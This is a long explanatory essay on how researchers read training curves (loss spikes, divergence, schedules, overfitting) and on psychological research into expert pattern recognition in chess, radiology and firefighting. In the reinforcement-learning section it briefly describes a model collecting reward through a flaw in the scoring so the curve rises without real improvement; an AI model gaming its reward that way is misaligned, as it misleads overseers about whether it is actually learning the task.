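# How researchers learn to read training curves at a glance, and what is lost when agents summarize the runs

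## What there is to read in a training run

Reading a training run means judging whether a machine-learning model is learning as it should from the measurements that the training program records. The model is usually a neural network, which is defined by a large set of numbers called weights that start at random values. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures the error in the network's predictions, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is one execution of this program, from the starting weights to the last step. For example, the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models, went through 450,000 steps of pre-training and 15.1 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models take as input.

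During a run, the program logs diagnostics, mainly loss, gradient statistics, rewards and evaluation scores. Researchers mostly view these as line plots, and experienced ones often notice that something is wrong before they can say why. The introduction to Google's deep-learning tuning playbook describes a "vast gulf" between the results of experts and those of less skilled people using methods that look similar. It adds that the experts readily admit some of what they do may not be well justified.

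AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) increasingly launch, watch and report on training runs, and a researcher who accepts an agent's report may never open the plot. This makes it a practical question what the skill of reading curves consists of. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, and that monitoring runs was among the uses that had grown notably since January. OpenAI estimated that the agents succeeded at this task 79% of the time, according to *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, November 2026).

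### The measurements

Loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.001 gives 6.9. Training loss is the loss on the batches the model is learning from. Validation loss is the loss on text that is not used to change the weights, so it shows how well the model predicts unfamiliar text. A loss curve plots either loss against training steps or the amount of data.

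The first point on the loss curve is informative. Andrej Karpathy's blog post *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019) advises checking it against the loss from uniform guessing, which is −ln(1/n) for n possible answers. For example, a language model with 50,304 possible tokens should give each one a probability of about 1/50,304 before training, so its loss should start near ln(50,304) = 10.83. If the loss starts at 12, the model is doing worse than chance because it puts high probability on particular tokens and is mostly wrong about them.

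The likely cause is a faulty initialization in which the random weights in the last layer are too large. If the raw scores for the tokens are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected starting loss is roughly 10.83 + σ²/2. A starting loss of 12 corresponds to a σ of about 1.5, whereas a sound initialization keeps σ well below 1. But a correct program also starts at 12 if its vocabulary has about 163,000 tokens, so someone who misremembers the vocabulary size will look for a bug that does not exist.

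The learning rate is the number that multiplies each correction before the program applies it to the weights. Most runs begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs from a tiny value to its peak; in *K2-Horizon* it starts at one ten-thousandth of the peak. The rate starts low because of the optimizer, the rule that turns corrections into weight changes. Adam, the most common optimizer, scales each weight's correction by a running average of that weight's recent squared gradients, and in the first steps this average is based on almost no data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 to 5% of all steps as a typical warmup for pre-training. The four K2-Horizon models that trained for 1.1 million steps warmed up for only 3,000, less than 0.3%.

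The gradient is the full list of corrections computed from the current batch, and the gradient norm is its overall size before the learning rate scales it. Many programs clip the gradient, shrinking it whenever its norm exceeds a ceiling. K2-Horizon's flagship hit its ceiling of 1.0 on about 1.5% of steps in the first phase of pre-training and 0.5% in the second. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide, describes training loss, validation loss and gradient norm as the usual default dashboard. It advises looking beyond the single norm to histograms of the gradients in each layer. These take a lot of experience to interpret, and von Csefalvay has seen competent practitioners disagree about them more than about almost any other topic.

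Reinforcement learning has its own plot, the reward curve. The model produces answers or actions, a reward function scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human preferences, another model, or an automatic test. The curve plots the average score, which should rise. It is harder to interpret than a loss curve because every update changes the outputs that will be scored next, so an error in the scoring can distort later learning. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems. Rewards can be noisy. The outputs can lose their variety, which is called entropy collapse. The model can also learn to collect reward through a flaw in the scoring, and the curve then rises as it would if the model were getting better at the task.

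Evaluation scores come from tests that researchers run on saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and they are noisier than they look. If a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point difference between two models may be due to chance. Karpathy recommends running the whole test set every time instead of smoothing results from small batches. Accuracy also changes in jumps, while loss changes smoothly. Hugging Face's course chapter *Understanding Learning Curves* gives the example of a classifier that should output 1 for a picture of a dog. When its output improves from 0.3 to 0.4, the loss falls, but accuracy doesn't change because both values round to the wrong answer. A model can therefore be learning steadily while its accuracy stays flat. Gains can mislead too, and Google's *A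 scientific approach to improving model performance* warns against adopting a change that did better only because of one lucky configuration.

### Common shapes and their rival causes

A healthy loss curve falls steeply at first, then slowly for the rest of the run. Curves from different healthy runs can look very similar. *K2-Horizon* compares four models, from 3.7 billion to 36 billion weights, that trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. When each model's loss is divided by its final value, the four curves nearly coincide. A reader can compare a new curve with one from an earlier or parallel healthy run, called a reference run.

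But a loss curve can also look good when the code has a bug. Karpathy says that training "fails silently". An off-by-one error may feed a language model the token it should predict, and the loss then falls because the answer is in the input. Von Csefalvay recalls production runs in which the loss kept falling and the gradient norm looked perfect while the quality of the generated text collapsed.

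A loss spike is a sudden rise in the loss, and many spikes are harmless. In one example, the loss of K2-Horizon's flagship jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, about 15 times the usual fluctuation, and training continued unaffected. The data is the obvious thing to suspect. Google's machine-learning course lists a burst of outliers in a badly shuffled batch as a possible cause of a sharp jump.

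The optimizer can produce the same spike even when nothing is wrong with the data. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traced seven spikes in a small language model. Before each, Adam's running average of squared gradients had been shrinking in some layers. Adam divides by the square root of that average, so its steps grow as the average shrinks. When the steps become too large for the local curvature of the loss, the loss jumps. *COPUS* (2026) describes related spikes that follow an increase in batch size, because the learning rate goes up at once while the average still reflects the old gradients.

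A rise in the loss can even be benign. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that the loss can rise when a language model is given a batch of gibberish, but also when it develops a new ability, such as learning from examples in its prompt.

When a run diverges, its loss rises and does not come back down. The training program may keep going, as *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) found with a model of molecules that would not have converged. Most readers would suspect the learning rate, often rightly. But Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, show how numerical precision can cause the same failure. They trained small models at the same high learning rate and varied only the precision of the last layer. The runs that used 16-bit numbers there diverged, while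 the 32-bit run stayed stable throughout.

Over a long run, Adam lets the raw scores for all tokens drift together. In exact arithmetic this shared shift has no effect, because the predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. In 16-bit arithmetic, larger scores leave fewer digits for those differences, and the rounding error grows until training breaks down. Lowering the learning rate slows the drift, so a researcher who tries that first may fix the run and conclude that the learning rate was the whole problem, without noticing the rounding error.

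Sudden improvements also need explaining, and the learning rate schedule can cause them. Under a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate stays at its peak for most of the run and falls only in the last 10 to 20% of steps. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows that the loss starts to improve much faster as soon as the rate begins to fall. Under a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually, the improvement slows toward the end of the run.

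In one explanation, the loss is shaped like a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights move downstream but bounce between the valley's sides, which hides their progress in the loss curve. At a lower rate, they settle to the floor and the progress becomes visible. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) expresses the effect as two terms in a formula for the loss. The term A·S₁^(−α) shrinks as S₁, the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, grows. The term −C·S₂ lowers the loss further as S₂ grows, where S₂ measures how much the rate has come down. During the decay, most of the drop in loss comes from the S₂ term.

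A change of data can make the loss drop just as abruptly. K2-Horizon's flagship model had an average loss of 0.65 over the last 100 steps of one late training stage and 0.51 over the first 100 steps of the next. The learning rate had already come down by then. The new stage had longer documents, and longer context makes the next token easier to predict, so the drop more likely came from easier text than from a better model.

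When a model overfits, its training loss keeps falling while its validation loss levels off and then rises. By then the model is fitting peculiarities of its training examples that do not carry over to others. The curves also diverge when the validation examples differ in kind from the training examples, in which case the problem is how the data was split. Google's course gives overfitting as the answer to its exercise on this pattern, and its list of remedies includes checking that the two sets are statistically equivalent.

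A high validation loss can also fall late in training. The ICLR Blogposts article trains a small network to add numbers modulo 113. The network memorizes its training examples early, but its validation loss stays high for many passes through the data, then drops sharply to zero as the network learns to compute the sum. Researchers call this grokking. An early-stopping rule like the one Hugging Face demonstrates, which ends training after three checks without improvement, could halt such a run before the drop.

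### Detecting, classifying and forecasting

A checklist that pairs each shape with one cause fails on all of these examples, because the same shape can have several causes. It also doesn't separate the three tasks involved in reading a curve, which are detecting that something is odd, classifying its cause, and forecasting how the run will end.

Spike detection is the easiest of these to write down as a rule. *K2-Horizon* scores each step by z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD), where m is the median loss over a recent window as long as 1% of the run, and MAD is the median absolute deviation from m. The constant makes z comparable to a number of standard deviations, and any z above 5 counts as a spike. The live run used a cruder monitor, which checked every 30 minutes for ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, at least one of them above 1.2. If it found them, it restarted the run from an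 earlier checkpoint.

Fixed thresholds like these depend on knowing what is normal for the run. When the flagship moved to a new data mixture, its loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, up from 0.88 at the end of the previous phase. This was normal after the change, though a loss of 1.10 would have been a sign of trouble a day earlier.

A reader usually can't classify a feature from the curve alone and has to know what else changed at that step, look at other diagnostics, or run an experiment. Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021), in *COCKPIT*, liken watching only the training and test loss to debugging software without access to its internal states. The molecular model's spikes appeared under several different shufflings of the data, which is evidence against a single bad batch as the cause. Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that set off quick spikes in their own runs, but new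 spikes came later, so the weakness lay at least partly in the weights or the optimizer. A researcher who names the cause at a glance is therefore either using such knowledge of the run or guessing the cause that has been most common in the past.

Forecasting matters because someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to a checkpoint or abandon the run. Engineers distinguish narrow spikes, which recover by themselves, from wide ones, which need intervention, but they can tell which kind they have only after the loss has stayed high for a while. One of the flagship's wide spikes began near 0.9, like the harmless one, and then reached 5.4.

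The gradient norm gave little warning of these spikes. In K2-Horizon's analysis, a rise of one standard deviation in its logarithm over the preceding ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but that rise may be the start of the spike itself, and a rise 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference. Slow failures can be even harder to foresee from the loss. Chen and colleagues trained two models of 404 million weights whose loss curves were almost identical for most of training, until the loss of the one with the higher learning rate began to climb steadily and irreversibly. In their precision experiments, the rounding error in the last layer grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, but few dashboards include it.

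## Theories of how experts come to recognize patterns

Psychologists have four main accounts of how experts recognize a pattern at a glance. Three describe a mechanism: the expert has stored thousands of familiar configurations, has learned to see differences that a beginner overlooks, or takes in a whole image at once. The fourth describes when quick judgments become accurate. The experiments behind these accounts used chessboards, X-rays, speech sounds and simple shapes, so applying the accounts to loss curves requires inference. The accounts lead to different advice about what a learner should study, and to different predictions about how much of the skill would survive a new architecture or optimizer.

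### Chunks and templates

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out what makes chess masters better than other players. He found that masters could reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds, while weaker players could not. The masters did not consider more moves or look further ahead than the weaker players did.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. On middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's memory was better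 only for arrangements that occur in chess.

Chase and Simon explained this with the chunk, a familiar configuration stored in long-term memory and recognized as one unit. Short-term memory holds only a handful of items, but each item can be the label of a whole chunk. They identified the chunks by timing the players, treating a pause of more than two seconds between pieces as the start of a new chunk. Pieces placed in quick succession tended to defend each other, stand side by side or share a color, while pieces separated by a long pause were related about as often as expected by chance. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 belonged to three stock types: pawn chains, castled kings and clusters of one color.

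They wrongly predicted that stronger players would recall bigger chunks but the same number of them. The master's first chunk was bigger, averaging 3.8 pieces against the beginner's 2.4, but he also recalled more chunks per board, 7.7 against 5.3.

Experiments on distraction raised a more serious problem. If the labels are held in short-term memory, doing another task should erase them. *Expert Memory*, a comparison of four theories (Gobet, 1998), describes a study in which players waited 30 seconds before rebuilding the board, in some conditions while doing another task. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%, even when that task involved chess.

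Gobet and Simon proposed template theory in response to such results. In this theory, a chunk that often recurs grows into a template, which has a fixed core and slots for details that vary. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* shows a template that their computer model acquired. Its core holds 13 pieces, and on a sample board the model filled slots with five more, including the white king and a rook. One label in short-term memory therefore gives access to 18 pieces. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, while storing a new chunk takes about eight seconds.

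The theory implies that players hold a few large units in memory. *Chunks in expert memory* reports a result that fits this: players mostly put back no more than three chunks per board. The theory also fits the speed of masters. In Gobet and Simon's experiment with 20 players, masters recalled about as much after one second as the next-strongest group did after ten.

Estimates of how many chunks a chess master knows come from extrapolating a computer simulation. They range from 10,000 to 100,000, and the most often quoted is 50,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this far too high, because one chunk might represent the same pattern in either color and anywhere on the board.

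Holding's estimate of fewer than 50,000 chunks depends on chunks that ignore location. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this assumption by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Swapping left and right preserves every attack and defense, but masters' recall fell from 77% to 63%, and weaker players' recall fell too. A simulation whose chunks all included exact locations showed a drop of almost the same size. These results count against Holding's estimate, but they don't establish the figure of 50,000, which remains an extrapolation about chess and doesn't directly indicate how many patterns a reader of training curves needs.

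Mastery must involve more than storing chunks. At eight seconds each, 50,000 chunks would take about 111 hours to store, but mastery takes around ten years. According to Gobet, this is partly because players must also build templates and connect the patterns to plans and moves. In the 1996 simulation, recall rose with the logarithm of the number of chunks, so each doubling of that number raised recall by about the same amount. If curve reading works similarly, a learner's first hundred cases will help far more than another hundred after the first thousand.

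On a training dashboard, a chunk might be simultaneous jumps in the loss and gradient norm while the learning rate is at its peak. A template might be a whole type of run, such as a language model on a warmup-stable-decay schedule, with slots for the vocabulary size, the peak learning rate and the steps at which the data changed. A researcher with this template would expect a certain starting loss by default and adjust that expectation for a model with a larger vocabulary.

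A learner should therefore study many complete runs of the kind they will work on, including healthy ones, and not just a few textbook shapes. They should also learn what to do about each pattern. Feedback on the outcome matters because it helps them connect the pattern to the right action.

Skill at recognizing patterns should transfer only partly to new settings. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) compared chess players who specialized in different openings. The players recalled positions and solved problems from their own openings about as well as players one standard deviation stronger. By analogy, a researcher who changes optimizer would keep the patterns that both optimizers produce and temporarily lose the rest. Even a switch from a linear to a logarithmic axis might impair recognition, as the mirror images did.

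De Groot's experiment would be easy to adapt to training curves. Researchers would see a dashboard for five seconds and redraw it from memory, then do the same with curves whose segments had been shuffled. If chunks explain the skill, experience should help a lot with the real dashboards but only a little with the shuffled ones.

### Learning to see differences

In the chunking account, experts add patterns to memory, whereas research on perceptual learning concerns how practice lastingly improves what a person can perceive in a stimulus. Eleanor and James Gibson argued in 1955 that the useful information is already in the stimulus and that learners come to extract it. In their experiments, people who practiced identifying scribbles became better at telling them apart, even though nobody told them whether they were right.

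Goldstone's review *Perceptual Learning* (1998) distinguishes four mechanisms. In one, attention weighting, people learn to notice the properties that matter for a task and disregard others. In one experiment, volunteers learned to sort squares by one property while another, irrelevant property also varied. Afterwards they could detect smaller differences in the relevant property, especially near the boundary between the two categories. A reader of loss curves might similarly learn to pay more attention to a spike's width, meaning how long the loss stays up, than to its height.

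Attention trained by practice can persist after it stops being useful. After people practice looking for a certain letter, it keeps drawing their attention in later tasks where they should ignore it. A researcher who has spent years watching for problems specific to Adam may keep looking for them with an optimizer that works differently.

In imprinting, a learner develops a detector for a particular stimulus or part of one. Goldstone cites a study in which doctors diagnosed skin disorders more easily when the case resembled one they had seen before, even if the resemblance had nothing to do with the disorder. In another study, people practiced judging how many dots were on a screen. After several hours they were as fast with 11 dots as with six, but only for arrangements they had seen in training. Someone who learns from one team's plots could likewise come to associate failure with that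 team's smoothing or axis limits.

Differentiation makes things that once looked or sounded alike seem distinct. Adult Japanese speakers often can't hear the difference between English "r" and "l", but Goldstone describes training that taught them to hear it, even in new words and voices. The training used natural words, many different speakers and immediate feedback. Varied examples usually slow learning at first but improve performance on unfamiliar ones.

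Unitization does the opposite, fusing several parts into one. People who searched for a target made up of three line segments became about five times faster with practice. But when the target combined a color and a shape, distracting items slowed people down almost as much after 1,664 trials as before. What people can fuse depends on the parts. Researchers might learn to see a loss curve and a gradient-norm curve as one shape, but not a curve and a color that encodes the batch size, though this is untested.

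In 2009, Philip Kellman and Patrick Garrigan proposed a simpler division between discovery and fluency. Kellman Lab's *Perceptual Learning* defines discovery as finding the information relevant to a task, including relations the learner did not register before, and fluency as extracting that information faster, more in parallel and with less attention. Kellman and Massey (2013) argue that people can develop both in almost any domain with complex structure.

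A test of curve reading should measure both accuracy and time, because a researcher can discover what to look for without becoming fluent at it. For example, someone may have learned to compare a spike with the learning rate schedule but still need a minute to do it. Time alone is not enough, since someone who blames every spike on a bad batch can answer instantly without having discovered what to look for.

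This research leads to more specific teaching advice than chunking does. The encyclopedia article *Perceptual Learning* (Ransom and Goldstone, 2024) suggests pairing items that people confuse, moving from easy cases to hard ones, asking learners to predict part of the stimulus, giving immediate feedback, using contrasting labels, and starting with exaggerated examples. For loss curves, a teacher could put a drop caused by a falling learning rate beside a drop caused by a switch to longer documents. The teacher could start with large drops and then move to subtle ones, or cover the right half of a plot and have the learner draw it. The labels would have to name causes that someone had verified by experiment.

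Practice cannot teach researchers to tell two plots apart if the plots do not differ, as may happen when one run diverges because of its learning rate and another because of rounding errors. The exercise then needs another measurement that does differ between the cases, such as the size of the raw scores.

Laboratory results on transfer are discouraging. People who practice judging small horizontal offsets often show no improvement on vertical ones, and some of the gain disappears when they switch to the other eye. Such simple tasks probably train early stages of vision, and Goldstone notes that learning at those stages generalizes least. The speech training is more encouraging. The equivalent for training curves would be a set of examples drawn from several optimizers, model sizes and plotting styles. The skill should then carry over to a new architecture as long as the same features still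 indicate the same causes.

### The first glance

Expert radiologists can detect subtle abnormalities in mammograms and chest X-rays shown for only a quarter of a second, too briefly to look around the image. Their accuracy is far from perfect but better than chance. *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020) sets out competing explanations.

According to the global-focal model, the expert compares the whole image with a stored expectation of what normal and abnormal images look like. Deviations from this expectation attract the expert's eyes, and the expert then inspects them closely. In a later version, the holistic model, this rapid comparison continues alongside a slower scan.

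The rival view is that the first glance yields only overall statistics, such as the average size and orientation of the things in the image. From these, a radiologist can tell that something is probably wrong and search more carefully, but has no better idea of where to start.

Under the global-focal model, a quick preview of an image should help a radiologist search it by marking out suspicious places. Waite and colleagues report that recent experiments, which combined a brief flash of the image with a search through a moving window, found no such benefit. This result is less of a problem for the statistical view than for the global-focal model, since a general suspicion need not speed up the search.

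Chunking could also explain experts' speed, because recognizing a chunk is very fast. Gobet cites an experiment in which chess players saw small boards with eight pieces for 150 milliseconds. The stronger players remembered 6.7 pieces on average and the weaker ones 4.5. Speed alone is therefore not evidence that experts process an image as a whole.

Shuffled material gives a better test, since shuffling destroys the overall structure but leaves a few small patterns by chance. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 45 such studies from chess, music, sports, programming and other fields. Experts remembered more than novices in 49 of 55 experiments. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Chase and Simon found no such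 advantage, but they tested only three people.

In the programming studies, where participants saw lines of code in random order, the correlation was 0.36. These results rule out a purely holistic account of expert memory. They do not show whether radiologists also form a quick impression of the whole when the task is to spot an abnormality rather than recall what they saw.

The experimental evidence for the first impression is also limited to flat images. A CT scan is a stack of hundreds of slices that the radiologist scrolls through, and no single slice can give an impression of the whole. A single loss curve is like a flat X-ray, but a dashboard with 60 panels is more like a CT scan.

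Expertise in spotting abnormalities is also narrow. The review *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reports that radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding Waldo in the children's picture books. Expertise also takes more than looking everywhere. Students who learned to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order covered more of the image but interpreted it no better than other students. A checklist that takes a researcher through every panel might likewise improve coverage without improving interpretation.

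Radiologists make errors on about 4% of the images they read in ordinary practice, but on about a third of the images that contain an abnormality. Similarly, a researcher who mostly sees healthy runs could be right nearly all the time and still miss many of the bad ones, so a test of curve reading needs separate error rates for healthy and bad runs.

If researchers do form such impressions of a loss curve, they need to see a great many healthy runs to learn what a normal one looks like. Comparing failures with each other would matter less, and feedback would only need to establish whether each run was sound. Radiologists seem to treat normal features as background. Goldstone cites a finding that, with experience, radiologists remember abnormal chest X-rays better and normal ones worse.

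The impression might also transfer well between models of different sizes, since the four K2-Horizon loss curves nearly coincided after rescaling. But a new batch size or smoothing setting changes how rough the line looks, which could cause false alarms. An experimenter could test what the impression contains by showing readers curves for a quarter of a second, then asking whether each was abnormal and where. Readers who can tell that a curve is abnormal but can't say where are probably using overall statistics.

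### When a quick judgment deserves trust

All these mechanisms can produce a mistaken judgment that feels just like a correct one. Daniel Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experts who rely on it. In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert recognizes a situation as typical and takes the first workable action that comes to mind. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein set out to identify where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed.

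Kahneman and Klein named two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough that observable cues have a stable relation to what happens next, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those relations through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Poker is regular enough even though luck plays a large part, because the cues are informative and good players learn to use them. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide, since people can feel sure of an intuition when neither condition holds.

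In *Educating Intuition* (2001), Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, in which feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, in which it is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who had a reputation for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

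Training runs offer both kinds of environment. Spike detection is fairly kind, because a researcher who thinks a spike is harmless can usually soon see whether the loss comes back down. Forecasting is harder to learn, because the outcome may take weeks and a researcher who stops a run that looks hopeless never finds out whether it would have recovered. If an engineer goes back to a checkpoint, skips some data and the run survives, the skipped data will seem to have caused the problem, even if the run would have survived anyway.

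Classifying causes can be wicked in almost the same way as the typhoid diagnoses were. If a lower learning rate steadies a run that rounding error had made unstable, the researcher becomes more confident in the wrong diagnosis. To get better feedback, researchers have to let some runs that look doomed continue, change one thing at a time, and write down a prediction before they know the outcome. They can afford this with small models but rarely with the largest ones.

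A familiar answer can also prevent someone from finding a better one. *Inflexibility of experts* describes chess problems with two solutions, a well-known one and a better but less familiar one. The well-known solution distracted even experts, who performed like players three standard deviations weaker. The strongest players were the least susceptible. A researcher who has fixed many runs by lowering the learning rate may similarly miss a better fix when the next one diverges.

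The first condition may not hold when researchers switch to a new optimizer. An optimizer that keeps no running average of squared gradients cannot produce spikes through the same mechanism as Adam, so experience with Adam's spikes is of little help in reading the new runs. The researcher's intuition deserves less trust until there are enough outcomes to check it against.

### Feedback, instruction and transfer

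The accounts disagree most clearly about whether learning requires feedback. The Gibsons' volunteers learned from exposure alone, and imprinting also works without feedback, but Kahneman and Klein consider feedback essential. Both views can be right because they concern different tasks. People can learn to tell two patterns apart through exposure, but they need to know the outcomes to learn what either pattern means. Someone who looks through hundreds of loss curves without learning how the runs ended might become good at noticing an unusual curve but remain bad at predicting whether the run will fail.

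Researchers also disagree about how much a teacher can put into words. Goldstone describes two studies with opposite results. In one, people who gained experience tasting beers became better at distinguishing them, but learning more flavor vocabulary did not help. In the other, college students read a short page about the shapes that distinguish male from female chicks, then sorted photographs nearly as well as professional chick sexers. Goldstone leaves open whether the page changed what the students saw or only told them which visible features to use.

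Some parts of curve reading seem quick to teach, as with the chick photographs. The advice to check the starting loss against uniform guessing takes one sentence, and a beginner can apply it the same day. Von Csefalvay's histograms of gradients, which competent practitioners disagree about, may be more like the beers.

Whether an expert's skill transfers to a new optimizer depends on what kind of knowledge the expert has. Holding believed that chess masters rely on general principles, many of them verbal, and on the gist of a position. Gobet also reviews research that found experts sort physics problems by abstract principle, while novices sort them by surface features. In this view, a researcher who understands why Adam's steps grow before a spike can work out what to expect from a different optimizer without having seen its curves.

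Gobet objects that general knowledge is too slow to explain what chess masters remember after seeing a position for one second. In template theory, experts reach general knowledge through patterns, so experienced researchers judging runs with an unfamiliar optimizer should lose much of their advantage over beginners at a glance. They should regain most of it with time to think and the full set of diagnostics. If they did as well as ever at a glance, that would be evidence that they use general principles, or an overall impression that does not depend on the optimizer.

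## Interviews and observation of experts at work

Psychologists have studied experts in the laboratory with chessboards and briefly shown X-rays, and have also gone to fire stations, hospitals and military exercises to learn how experts make decisions that matter. In 1985 Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed officers who command crews at fires. The officers usually reported considering only one option. The researchers had expected officers under time pressure to compare only two options instead of many, and had thought even that hypothesis radical.

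### The fireground study

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 officers who had at least 12 years of firefighting experience and averaged 23. The officers recounted 32 demanding incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. The interviewers identified 156 decision points in these accounts, moments when the officer could have acted differently. By the officers' estimates, 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

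At 127 of the decision points (81%), the officer recognized a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. At 18 (just under 12%), the officer compared two or more options. At the other 11, the officer had to work out a response to an unfamiliar problem. Some accounts of the study quote the 12% and others the 80%, but both come from this coding. The report's discussion counts 16 comparisons instead of 18, which makes little difference.

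Even the comparisons were brief. One officer needed to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned. He considered only safety when he chose a ladder instead of the remains of the stairway.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a decision. Officers usually couldn't name an alternative to what they had done, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested an option themselves. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) explains that these questions directed attention to moments when common sense was not enough. But an interviewer who thinks of more alternatives will also find more decisions in which the officer considered only one option.

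Later studies found lower shares of recognition, as Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, reports:

| Decision makers | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Urban fire commanders, second study, experts | 48 | 58% |
| Urban fire commanders, second study, novices | 33 | 46% |
| Wildland fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in training | 55 | 42% |
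| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

Klein says part of the difference arose because the first study included trivial decisions, while the second covered only nonroutine command decisions. The original report, however, describes its decision points as non-trivial. The type of decision did matter in the wildland study, where commanders used recognition for 56% of decisions about fighting the fire but only 39% of organizational ones, such as whether to relieve someone of command. Coders also classed a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had contrasted two options, even briefly.

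*Strategies of Decision Making* (Klein, 1989) puts the share of decisions that experts make by recognition above 90% when routine decisions are included, so no single percentage describes how often they rely on it. The evidence that experience increases this reliance is thin, because the 12-point gap between experts and novices in the second fire study is about as large as its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

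One incident in the first study suggests what happens when experts face something outside their experience. A tank ruptured at an oil pumping station, and the flames rose more than 50 feet. The local crews had never seen anything like it. They compared options at eight of the 22 decision points, versus ten of 134 in all the other incidents combined. The commander recalled that "our heads were like stone". The fire took a week to contain, and consultants who had fought fires of that size saw immediately what to do. The crews made many of these decisions in groups and over several hours, so inexperience was not the only difference. Still, a team training a much larger model than it ever has before may be in a similar position.

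Direct observation partly supports the interviews. Klein's team watched Army officers plan an operation for five hours and counted 27 decisions. About 20 took less than a minute each, and only one involved any sign of comparing options. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) also cites a study of air-defense incidents on Navy cruisers, in which officers compared options less than 5% of the time. An observer can miss a comparison that nobody voices, but people planning together have to say much of their reasoning aloud.

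Researchers who monitor training runs usually have more time than a fire commander. Klein expects people to compare options more when they have time, when the data are abstract, and when they must justify the decision to others. All three conditions can hold for someone deciding whether to stop an expensive run. But the design engineers had no time pressure and still relied on recognition for 60% of difficult decisions. Researchers may judge by recognition whether a spike is harmless, and compare options more often when deciding what to do about a failing run.

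### From recognition to action

In the recognition-primed decision model, by recognizing a situation as typical, an expert knows which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and what action people usually take.

Klein illustrates this with a basement fire in a four-story apartment building. The commander saw no smoke from outside, then found flames in a laundry chute. He concluded that the fire had just started to climb the chute. His goal was therefore to put it out before it spread, and the cue he looked for was how far up it had gone. He expected his crews to get above the fire in time, so he sent them with hoses to the first and second floors.

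The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The commander walked to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the roof. This did not fit a small fire in a shaft. He pictured the flames reaching the top floor and pushing smoke along the hall. He called for more crews and switched from fighting the fire to getting people out. The front stairway, which had been irrelevant a few minutes earlier, became the main escape route.

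In the simplest version of the model, the expert recognizes the situation and acts at once. If there is time, the expert first mentally simulates the action in this particular setting, looking for what could go wrong. If the expert finds a flaw, they modify the action or move on to the next most typical one.

Klein and colleagues describe a commander who had to rescue a semiconscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and she was lying face down. Turning her would have endangered her and his crew. A standard rescue strap had the same problem, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. He then remembered the belts that firefighters use to secure themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He considered all of this in less than a minute and never compared one piece of equipment with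 another.

The belt was made for a firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander later realized that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and better. He had taken the first option that seemed good enough, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Satisficing is quick, but the expert may never think of a better option, and mental simulation catches only the flaws that the expert can imagine.

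The third part of the model concerns expectations that fail. In one house fire, an officer led his crew inside and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the flames. The water had less effect than he expected. The house was also growing very hot, yet it was strangely quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and within a minute of his order the floor collapsed.

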